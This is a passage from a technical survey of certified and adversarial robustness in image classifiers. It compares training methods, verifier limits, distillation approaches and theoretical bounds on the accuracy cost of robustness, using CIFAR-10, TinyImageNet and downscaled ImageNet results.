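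Bunzel matched the architectures by hand, using stand-ins for 94 of the 184 matched models because nobody has published their networks' accuracy with ordinary training. For example, the reference for WideResNet-70-16, a very large convolutional network, is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A smaller stand-in probably understates the accuracy lost to robust training. The most robust model for ℓ2 changes, a WideResNet-70-16, has 95.51% clean accuracy, so it appears to gain 0.17 points from robust training.

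One of the stand-in references for CIFAR-100 looks like a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference, so the reference must be 95.34%. That is exactly the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 and close to the best CIFAR-100 result on his list (96.08%). Measured against his CIFAR-100 figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, 80.75%, the loss would be 5.6 points. If other WideResNet-70-16 models have the same reference, the average loss of 17.5 points is too high. The average over exact matches, 14.0 points, is safer but covers only ten models.

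Even the exact matches are imperfect comparisons. For ImageNet, Bunzel compared robust networks that have a modified first stage with ordinary networks that have the original one. He also used an older set of public weights for the ordinary networks, although better-trained ones exist. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ changes were trained on extra data, which the ordinary references generally lack. The weaker references and the extra data both make adversarial training appear to reduce accuracy less than it does.

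With those reservations, CNN7's cost of robustness at 8/255 (13.1 points) is well above the average of 7.9 for exact matches, which range from 2.2 to 15.8. A small network trained for a short time probably loses more accuracy to robustness than a large one. Very large training runs reduce this loss further. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. No certified network comes near those figures at that radius, so certification accounts for a larger share of the total cost as adversarial training improves.

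### What a 1.2% certificate rate means

The teacher's certificate rate of 1.2% at 2/255 reflects how hard the network is to verify. Before running branch and bound on an image, De Palma's software tried two quick bounding methods, IBP and CROWN, and searched for a counterexample with a PGD attack. The teacher is wrong on about 27% of the full test set, counting both its errors on clean images and those AutoAttack causes. For most of the remaining images, the software found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

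The teacher withstands AutoAttack on more images than its student (73.26% against 70.71%), although its certificate rate is less than one-fiftieth of the student's. Ranking the two by certified accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that adversarial training had failed to make the teacher robust.

But the teacher's lead under attack is uncertain, because too few of its predictions are certified to give more than a very weak lower bound on its robust accuracy. If stronger attacks lowered the teacher's measured robust accuracy by three points and left the student's unchanged, the student would be ahead.

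Adversarially trained networks also vary in how hard they are to verify. On TinyImageNet, the teacher withstands attack on 34.17% of the images, and the verifier certified 17.4% of its sample. The penalty on the absolute size of that teacher's weights was five to ten times as strong as for the CIFAR-10 teachers. This may have made verification easier, because large weights widen the bounds that verifiers compute, but the radius was also smaller and De Palma did not test the explanation.

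### Whether the loss arises in training or in verification

A verifier cannot change a network's labels, so any clean accuracy lost to certification is lost in training. Melis and colleagues tested the effect of an IBP loss term by training CNN7 students to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, once with the term and once without. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student without the term had 88.64% clean and 73.62% attack accuracy, nearly the same as the teacher's 88.67% and 72.41%. The student with the term had 79.21% and 68.39%. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 77.08% without the term and 53.69% with it, although the teachers in those two runs may have differed.

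Imitation alone therefore loses no accuracy, and CNN7 is large enough to match the teacher's accuracy. The IBP term lowers clean accuracy by about 9 points at 2/255 and about 23 at 8/255, which is nearly all of the accuracy lost to certification.

Verification affects certified accuracy, the other side of the tradeoff. A perfect verifier would add almost nothing to the certified accuracy of De Palma's student networks at 8/255. On the full test sets, it could add at most 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4.4 on TinyImageNet and 3.9 on downscaled ImageNet. The gains would probably be smaller, because AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the uncertified images.

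Weak verifiers still cause some of the loss in clean accuracy, because training uses the IBP term to make proofs possible. If a verifier could certify every image on which the teacher is truly robust, the term would be unnecessary and users could deploy the teacher itself. Melis and colleagues found on TinyImageNet that reducing the term's weight steadily raises clean accuracy, while certified accuracy rises for a while and then collapses. With a stronger verifier, the collapse would come at a smaller weight, so training could stay closer to the teacher.

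The student loses accuracy mostly on images where attacks can already change the teacher's correct label. At 8/255, the teacher labels 78.16% of the images correctly, and attacks overturn 36.54 points of that. The student labels 55.13% correctly, and attacks overturn 18.33 points. Certification therefore lowers accuracy by 23.03 points, of which 18.21 come from correct labels that are not robust and 4.82 from correct labels that survive attack. At 2/255, the corresponding losses are 4.13 and 2.55 points. These are net figures, since the two networks may label different images correctly.

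The teacher has higher measured accuracy whether none, some or all of the inputs are attacked. The student's advantage is that its robustness is proved for 35.52% of the test images at 8/255, whereas the verifier certified none of the 500 images on which it tested the teacher. A user who would be satisfied with resistance to known attacks therefore has no reason to give up the 23 points of accuracy.

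That comparison depends on good adversarial training. Mao and colleagues' plain PGD network has 35.93% attack accuracy at 8/255, slightly below their certified MTL-IBP network (36.02%), but their EDAC network has 42.48%. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) examines when certified training helps against attacks. It focuses on catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses almost all its resistance to multi-step attacks. Adding an IBP-based term prevented this. On PreActResNet18, at the very large radius of 24/255, the added term also gave better attack accuracy than adversarial training with a five-step attack. On shallower networks with long training schedules, pure IBP training beat a ten-step baseline on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

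The benefit depends on tuning the IBP term for it. When De Palma and colleagues weighted the term to make PreActResNet18 easy to certify at 8/255, accuracy under attack fell well below that of the same training without the term. They also found that adversarial training with more attack steps lowers the IBP loss, even though that training does not use bounds. Robustness and provability therefore overlap somewhat, so the three-way test describes where clean accuracy is lost but does not isolate two independent mechanisms.

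### How distillation recovers some of the accuracy

Since the teacher has the clean accuracy that the student lacks, De Palma used it as a source of training targets. Training one network to imitate another is called knowledge distillation. His method, CC-Dist, works as follows:

1. Train a CNN7 adversarially with a ten-step PGD attack and freeze it. This is the teacher.
2. Run the teacher on each unmodified training image and record its features, the numbers that enter its last layer. There are 512 of them, or 1,024 for downscaled ImageNet.
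3. Attack the student on the same image and record the student's features on the attacked copy.
4. Use IBP to compute a lower and an upper bound on each of the student's features over all allowed changes.
5. Pull both bounds towards the attacked feature, keeping only a fraction α of the distance. α is the same weight that CC-IBP uses to mix attacked and pessimistic scores.
6. For each feature, square the distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the shortened interval. Add up the squares, multiply by 5 divided by the number of features, and add the result to the CC-IBP loss.

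Suppose a feature is 1.0 on the attacked image, its IBP bounds are 0 and 3, and the teacher's value is 1.5. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma used α = 0.01, which shortens the interval to 0.99–1.02 and gives a penalty of 0.51² = 0.26. At 8/255 he used α = 0.5, which gives an interval of 0.5–2.0 and a penalty of 1.0² = 1. The student therefore mostly learns to match the teacher on attacked images at 2/255, while at 8/255 it also has to keep the whole range of possible feature values near the teacher's.

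The table compares CC-IBP with and without distillation, averaged over six runs. Each pair gives clean and then certified accuracy in percent. The last column is the gain in clean accuracy divided by the gap between CC-IBP and the teacher.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Clean gain (points) | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 | 1.76 | 21% |
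| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 1.05 | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 2.55 | 43% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 | 2.21 | 16% |

Certified accuracy also rose on every benchmark except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the change is within the noise. Distillation also helped when De Palma added it to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R (adversarial training with a penalty on loose bounds). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, those methods gained 1.4 to 3.1 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, any gains for SABR and MTL-IBP were indistinguishable from chance.

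The teacher has to be robust. When De Palma used an ordinarily trained teacher at 2/255, the student's clean accuracy was almost unchanged (81.48%), but its certified accuracy fell to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher. A more accurate teacher also doesn't always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a PreActResNet18 teacher with 50.90% clean accuracy produced a student with 43.03%, while a CNN7 teacher with 47.18% produced one with 44.08%. De Palma trained the larger teacher for only 30 epochs instead of 100, so longer training might reverse the result.

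Melis and colleagues distil the teacher's output instead of its features. Their method, AD-CERT, minimizes

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x′) + α · IBP loss

where x is the original image and x′ the attacked one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher affects only the attack part of the loss and leaves the bounds alone.

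The gradient of the KL term with respect to the student's score for a class is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's, so it is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives "truck" 80% and "car" 10%, the student matches that ratio when its "truck" score is ln 8, or about 2.1, higher than its "car" score. Ordinary adversarial training uses a target of 100% for the correct class, which no finite gap can reach, so it keeps pushing the scores apart. Melis and colleagues suggest that finite target gaps make the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

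In published results, AD-CERT has slightly higher certified accuracy than CC-Dist but lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reaches 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 81.55% and 64.60% for CC-Dist. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT reaches 40.06% and 28.19%, compared with 43.78% and 27.88% for CC-Dist. Compared with Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks, which are trained without a teacher, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 0.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 4.1 points higher on TinyImageNet, and its certified accuracy is higher on both. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its clean accuracy is 0.6 points lower than MTL-IBP's and its certified accuracy is 0.4 points higher.

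Melis and colleagues also claim a much larger advantage for AD-CERT over CC-Dist, up to 5.4 points of certified accuracy, from a comparison in which both methods share a teacher, a codebase and a verifier. CC-Dist certifies only 59.80% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in that comparison, whereas De Palma's six runs average 64.43%. The shared settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might shrink the difference. The settings probably account for most of the 5.4 points. De Palma found that distilling features worked better than distilling scores, but his version of score distillation mixed IBP bounds into the scores, which AD-CERT avoids.

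### How much of the cost to blame on the training method

CC-Dist changes CC-IBP's training but keeps its architecture, radius, data and verifier. It recovers some clean accuracy without losing certified accuracy, so certification did not require that part of CC-IBP's loss. The avoidable part is at least 43% of the clean-accuracy gap between CC-IBP and the teacher on TinyImageNet, and at least 21% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A better method might recover more.

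Better training may not recover all of the lost accuracy. The teacher shows that CNN7 can reach 88.23% clean and 73.26% attack accuracy, but there may be no setting of its weights that gives 88% clean accuracy together with 64% certified accuracy under existing verifiers. At 8/255, the combination of ReLU networks and interval bounds seems a more likely cause of the loss than the training method. Three certified training methods gained little or nothing from a teacher, and the 1-Lipschitz SortNet certifies about 5 points more at similar clean accuracy.

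For a new task, distillation can test the training method before anyone redesigns the network. If clean accuracy rises at equal certified accuracy, the network was capable of better clean accuracy than the original training achieved. A null result is weaker evidence, because the teacher or the settings may be at fault. In De Palma's timings, training the teacher and the distilled student took about 17% longer than training with CC-IBP alone on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and about 70% longer on TinyImageNet, where the teacher needed more epochs.

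## Estimating how much of the cost the data make unavoidable

No training method or verifier can recover accuracy that the data rule out. At a given radius, the unavoidable drop in clean accuracy is the difference between the best possible classifier and the best one that also reaches a stated robust accuracy. This definition doesn't involve proofs, but any upper limit on robust accuracy also applies to certified accuracy. An exact calculation requires the full probability distribution of images and labels, which nobody knows for photographs. Researchers have instead used toy problems, distances between real images, and estimated distributions.

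### A toy problem where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which they could prove a conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has d + 1 numerical features:

- The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

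Suppose p = 0.95, d = 3,072 and η = 0.054. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.018, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that maximizes clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.108 can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1, keeps its sign because the change is too small to flip it.

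Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19%. The strong feature contradicts the label on 5% of clean examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. The attack makes the weak features point to the wrong class. On the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, the inputs then look exactly like the clean conflicts, but the correct label is the opposite one. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, so it is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19%. It can't make up the difference on the other 5%, where every feature now points to the wrong class,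 because being right there would require errors on clean examples whose features all agree, which are far more common.

The limit loosens quickly as clean accuracy falls. At 96% clean accuracy it is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches that last point, with 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy at any radius below 1. Full robustness therefore costs about 5 points of clean accuracy in this problem. More training data would not reduce the cost, because the proof concerns the distribution itself. (Robust training may also need more examples than ordinary training, but that is a separate problem.)

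Whether photographs contain such features is an empirical question. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. They ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label and trained on only the most correlated ones. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

### Clean error and boundary error

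Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an allowed perturbation can change the label. In the toy problem above, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has 1% clean error and at least 80% boundary error, while the classifier that uses only the strong feature has 5% clean error and 0% boundary error. For a network trained on photographs, the share of images on which attacks change a correct label is a lower bound on boundary error.

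Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an even simpler problem, in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labels alternate between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but every input lies within ε of a stripe's edge, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error. No classifier has a robust error below 50%, because any input x and its neighbour x + ε have opposite labels, and allowed changes can move both to the same point, so at most one of them can be robustly correct. Every label is certain, so the conflict comes only from how close the classes are.

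Their training method, TRADES, minimizes a differentiable version of the same sum. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and attacked inputs, and a parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. On the stripes, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows the stripes, and a very small λ leads to the constant classifier. The decomposition holds for every classifier, so it shows where a particular network's errors lie but not the lowest total that any classifier could achieve.

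### How far apart the classes are

No classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on the stripes, because inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that such a classifier exists whenever the classes are more than 2ε apart. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and more than 2ε from every other. A change of size ε alters each distance by at most ε, so the altered input is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other.

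They then measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values from 0 to 1. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image of another class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Largest radius the closest pair allows |
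|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column is half the smaller distance. For CIFAR-10 it is about 27/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. To get the SVHN figures, Yang and colleagues excluded three of the 73,257 training images, including a picture that appears twice with different labels. They found similar duplicates in Restricted ImageNet.

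The measurements show that almost no images in these datasets are so close to an image with a different label that their perturbation balls overlap at the usual radii. Standard networks can also fit such data robustly. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's test images, it had 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under a PGD attack on those same images.

But neither result shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists for new images. The theorem requires a gap between all the images that two classes can produce, not just those in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if close pairs are too rare to appear in a test set, high accuracy and robustness should still be achievable on that set. They therefore reject the example of Tsipras and colleagues as unrealistic, since its normal distributions overlap and the proof needs a large radius relative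 to the distance between the class averages.

However, a sample from that toy problem would pass the same separation test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with d = 3,072 and η = 0.054, the weak features have so much independent noise that even the closest two examples with opposite labels would typically differ by about 3.8 in some feature, roughly 35 times the attacker's radius of 0.108. A network could memorize the sample and be perfectly robust on it, but on fresh examples no classifier with 99% clean accuracy could exceed 19% robust accuracy. The attack only has to move an example to where the other class is more probable, even if no other example in the sample is nearby.

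ℓ∞ distance also makes separation easy to achieve. The CIFAR-10 result means only that any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in at least one of their 3,072 colour values.

Human vision is better evidence that photographs differ from the toy problem, because people can usually still recognize an image after a change of 8/255. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a classifier that used only the features people use would still lose some clean accuracy.

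### A limit from class overlap

A different approach starts from Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. If P(k | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class k, the best classifier always picks the most probable class, and its error is

β = E[ 1 − max over k of P(k | x) ]

Bayes error is zero if every image has one certain label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate how this error changes when each image is replaced by a random one within the allowed radius. The replacement spreads each class out, so classes that were close together begin to overlap. They prove that it never lowers the Bayes error. On two artificial datasets with two features each, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15, the error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on one and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the other.

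The Bayes error of the blurred data is a lower bound on robust error. If a classifier is robustly correct on 70% of images, it is also correct on every blurred copy of those images, so its error on the blurred data is at most 30%. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve on that data, so it is also at most 30%.

Zhang and Sun use a stricter formula for CIFAR-10. They label every point with its most probable class after blurring, then blur those labels a second time. Where the labels now mix, they count all blurred images as unavoidable errors. Elsewhere, they add the remaining Bayes error. At a radius of 2/255, which the abstract doesn't state, the total is 32.51%, limiting robust accuracy to 67.49%.

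The formula requires a probability density for each class. Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds up the bumps. The width of the bumps determines how much probability falls between the known images, and therefore how much the classes overlap. The paper gives no width or other settings for CIFAR-10, which has only 5,000 training images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

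#### Testing the 67.49% limit

A classifier that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255, so the limit applies at both radii. Adversarially trained networks have since passed 74% attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best one in Bunzel's collection has 75.28%. Attack accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so these results don't strictly refute the limit. But the limit holds only if, for the best network, AutoAttack missed a successful change on at least 7.8% of the test images, or about a tenth of those that seemed robust, which seems unlikely. AutoAttack's error was at most 1.4 points on De Palma's certified networks at 8/255, though it may be larger on networks that are harder to analyse.

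Networks also exceed the limit when attacked at 2/255 itself. Tsipras and colleagues already reported 69.92% accuracy under PGD in 2018 with an ordinary ResNet, and De Palma's teacher network reaches 73.26% under AutoAttack.

None of the certified networks trained with interval bounds exceeds the 67.49% limit. The best at 2/255, from Melis and colleagues, has 65.08% certified accuracy. Zhang and Sun present this limit as consistent with the slow progress of certified training, from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. But the limit applies to every classifier, with or without a proof, so the high accuracies under attack are evidence against it. Certified accuracy could still stall below 67.49% for other reasons, such as the limitations of a particular kind of certificate.

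Randomized smoothing can test the 67.49% limit without relying on attacks. For a 32 × 32 colour image, every ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.435. A smoothed classifier with certified accuracy above 67.49% at that ℓ2 radius would therefore refute the limit, up to the small failure probability of its certificates.

The estimates conflict with measured clean accuracy (accuracy without any attack). Zhang and Sun put the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, between 3.1% and 5.2% before any blurring. Even the lower figure would limit clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 96.9%, but large pretrained networks exceed 99%. Zhang and Sun say that any extra training data must count as part of the distribution, so the limit might not apply to those networks. In that case, the 67.49% figure isn't a limit on every classifier either.

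#### Where the calculation probably fails

The estimated density is the most doubtful assumption. Yang and colleagues found that no two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are closer than 0.212. The formula gives an overlap only when images are closer than three times the radius, which is 0.024 for a radius of 2/255, so it would give an unavoidable error of zero if applied to the images themselves. The 32.51% therefore comes from probability that the density estimate placed between the images, where there is little data to check it.

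Zhang and Sun counter the separation argument by saying that cameras and compression lose information, so some images have no certain label. They cite a project in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and more than a third did not get a unanimous label. Some of those images are ambiguous, but a single careless answer is enough to prevent unanimity, so the share is weak evidence of the size of the Bayes error.

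The second blurring is also a mistake if the formula is meant as a strict limit. Suppose two equally common classes have one possible input each, at 0 and 2.5, and the radius is 1. A classifier with its boundary at 1.25 is always right, even under attack. After the first blurring, the classes cover −1 to 1 and 1.5 to 3.5, which don't overlap. After the second, they cover −2 to 2 and 0.5 to 4.5, so their labels mix between 0.5 and 2. That region contains a quarter of each class's inputs from the first blurring, so the formula gives a limit of 75% on robust accuracy, although the true maximum is 100%.

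The formula can still give a plausible answer when the density is known. Zhang and Sun could write down the density of Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. The formula gives a limit of 85.72% on this dataset, and their certified network reached 84.24%.

### What to estimate for a new dataset

Contradictory pairs give a reliable lower bound on robust error. For each test image, a program can search for test images of other classes within 2ε in the norm of the threat model. No classifier can be robustly correct on both images in such a pair. If 10,000 test images contain 120 such pairs with no image in common, at least 120 images must fail, and robust accuracy on that test set can't exceed 98.8%. Many of the pairs may be correctable labelling errors, so they are worth inspecting before accepting the bound. If the search finds no pairs, the test set doesn't force any loss,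 but the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows that the distribution still might.

The best clean accuracy any network has reached limits how much of the accuracy loss ambiguous labels can explain. If a network reaches 99% clean accuracy, the Bayes error is about 1% or less. If no strong network exists, several people can independently label a random sample of images. The average share of votes for each image's most common label is then a rough estimate of the highest possible clean accuracy. With few annotators, this estimate tends to be too high because some of them agree by chance.

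Density estimates are more useful for data with a handful of features than for images. Two checks can expose a bad estimate. With the radius set to zero, the estimated limit should be no lower than the clean accuracy of an existing network. The estimated limit should also change little when the kernel width is halved or doubled. If either check fails, the estimate at the real radius is not evidence of an unavoidable loss of accuracy.

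Tsipras and colleagues give a rule of thumb for linear models. With labels coded as +1 and −1, a feature helps a robust classifier only if the average of label times feature is at least about ε, because an attacker can neutralize weaker features. In their toy problem, this average is 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.054 for each weak one, so only the strong feature is worth using at ε = 0.108. The clean accuracy lost by dropping the features below the threshold is a first estimate of how much a linear model loses by being robust, though a nonlinear model might lose less.

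The unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is at most the smallest loss among existing robust networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network in Bunzel's collection has 93.6% clean accuracy, about 6 points below the best ordinary networks. De Palma's certified networks have 55.18%, about 44 points below. The data can therefore account for at most about 6 of the 44 points, provided the robust network's true robust accuracy is at least as high as the certified networks' 35.05%. This condition fails only if AutoAttack overestimates the robust network's accuracy under attack by more than 40 points.

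## Checking what the certification method can represent

The certification method, like the data, may limit clean accuracy. Each certification method gives useful proofs only for some networks, and if none of those networks is accurate, better training can't help. Theorists have studied which functions networks can compute while remaining certifiable with IBP or tighter bounding methods, and which functions 1-Lipschitz networks can compute.

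### How intervals lose information

IBP loses information because it ignores how quantities depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x by [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], although the difference is always 0.

The damage depends on how a network writes its function. Take a ramp that equals 1 for negative x, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two formulas give exactly this ramp:

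A(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

B(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the output of both networks lies between 0 and 1. IBP finds that range for B, but for A it gives −1 to 2, because it treats the two ReLU terms as independent. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) makes this point with another pair of networks for the same ramp. A failed proof for one network therefore doesn't rule out a proof for another network with identical outputs.

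### A certifiable network always exists

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function f on a bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs in the region. Therefore, for any accurate network that is robust but unprovable, there is another network with almost identical outputs whose robustness plain IBP can prove.

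The proof builds the network by cutting f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it lays a grid over the inputs, finds the grid boxes on which f is high enough to fill the slice, and adds a bump that equals 1 on each such box and falls to 0 just outside it. A final ReLU step caps each slice's sum of bumps at 1, so the IBP error from any one slice is at most δ/2. At most two slices add error to the lower bound and two to the upper bound, so each bound is off by at most δ.

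Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to other activation functions, including S-shaped ones.

The theorem gives no training method and no useful limit on network size. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a grid with only two cells per colour value already has 3^3,072 possible boxes, a number with more than 1,400 digits. A better construction might need far fewer neurons, but converting an arbitrary robust network into one whose robustness IBP can prove is NP-hard, so an efficient general procedure is unlikely to exist.

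### Why three points are enough to defeat IBP

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers a dataset of three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at every radius below 1. The paper proves that no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, lets IBP certify robustness at all of those radii.

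Such a network would have to be negative just left of −1, positive between −1 and 1, and negative just right of 1, so its output would be 0 at both −1 and 1. By the paper's main theorem, when a network gives the same output at two different inputs, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. Here, the IBP bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) include 0. That interval fits within some radius below 1 of the middle point, so the proof for that radius fails.

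A small network shows how this fits with the positive theorem. Define a step that rises from 0 to 1 around a position c:

S(x; c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − c + 0.01) / 0.02)

The classifier 2·S(x; −1) − 2·S(x; 1) − 1 has the right sign at all three points. Within 0.99 of any of them, both steps are flat, and the IBP bounds are exact. At radius 0.995 around the middle point, the true minimum is 0.5, but IBP gives a lower bound of 0 and the proof fails. With narrower steps, the radius at which the proof fails gets closer to 1 but never reaches it.

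Unlike the impossibility theorem, the positive theorem allows a small error. This error matters only where the true output is close to zero, which in this example means at radii just below 1. For any single radius below 1, some network can be proved robust, but no one network can be proved robust at all of these radii.

Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. That seems wrong for the usual benchmarks, which test at radii far below the limit. On CIFAR-10, training images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and the usual radius is 8/255, or about 0.031. Suppose each class's score is minus the distance from the input to the nearest training image of that class. Within 8/255 of a training image, the correct score is at least −0.031 and every other score is at most −0.181. By the positive theorem, some network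 approximates these scores with IBP bounds that are off by at most 0.07, which still leaves the correct class ahead. So IBP could certify every CIFAR-10 training image at 8/255 on that network. The network might be impossibly large, though, and the argument doesn't cover new images.

A second result from Mirman and colleagues holds at smaller radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If points with alternating labels are spaced 2 apart, IBP cannot prove any such network robust at radius α once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up). That is 9 points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 at 0.1. A network with one hidden layer can still classify these points robustly, so the failure comes from requiring an IBP proof. A second hidden layer removes this limit, because IBP can certify the clipped steps above for any number of such points at a radius of 0.99.

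### What tighter relaxations add

Verifiers can use tighter bounds than IBP's. A convex relaxation replaces the exact relation between a neuron's input and output with a larger convex region that a linear program can optimize over. The triangle relaxation is the tightest one that treats each neuron separately. For a ReLU with input v between −1 and 1, it allows any output that is at least 0, at least v and at most (v + 1)/2. CROWN uses only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons jointly.

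*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which piecewise-linear functions have a ReLU network whose bounds are exact on every box of inputs. The table gives the paper's results, plus a later result in the last cell.

| Relaxation | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
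| CROWN | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes, with a suitable network |

The "no" entries for several inputs hold even for max(x, y), which a network can write as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2. The triangle relaxation allows values up to y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. No other way of writing the function makes the triangle bounds exact on every box. This is surprising because evaluating the function at the box's lowest and highest corners gives exact bounds.

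The last cell comes from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024), which proves that every continuous piecewise-linear function can be represented by some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. But for a network already trained, even the best relaxation that handles one layer at a time can be wrong by any amount. In the paper's example, a first layer turns a square of inputs into pairs (u₁, u₂) that include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable pairs is 1. A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the function is 0, so the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0. Treating any fixed number of layers jointly doesn't remove the problem in general, but splitting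 the input region into pieces does. Branch and bound also avoids the problem, by splitting on neurons.

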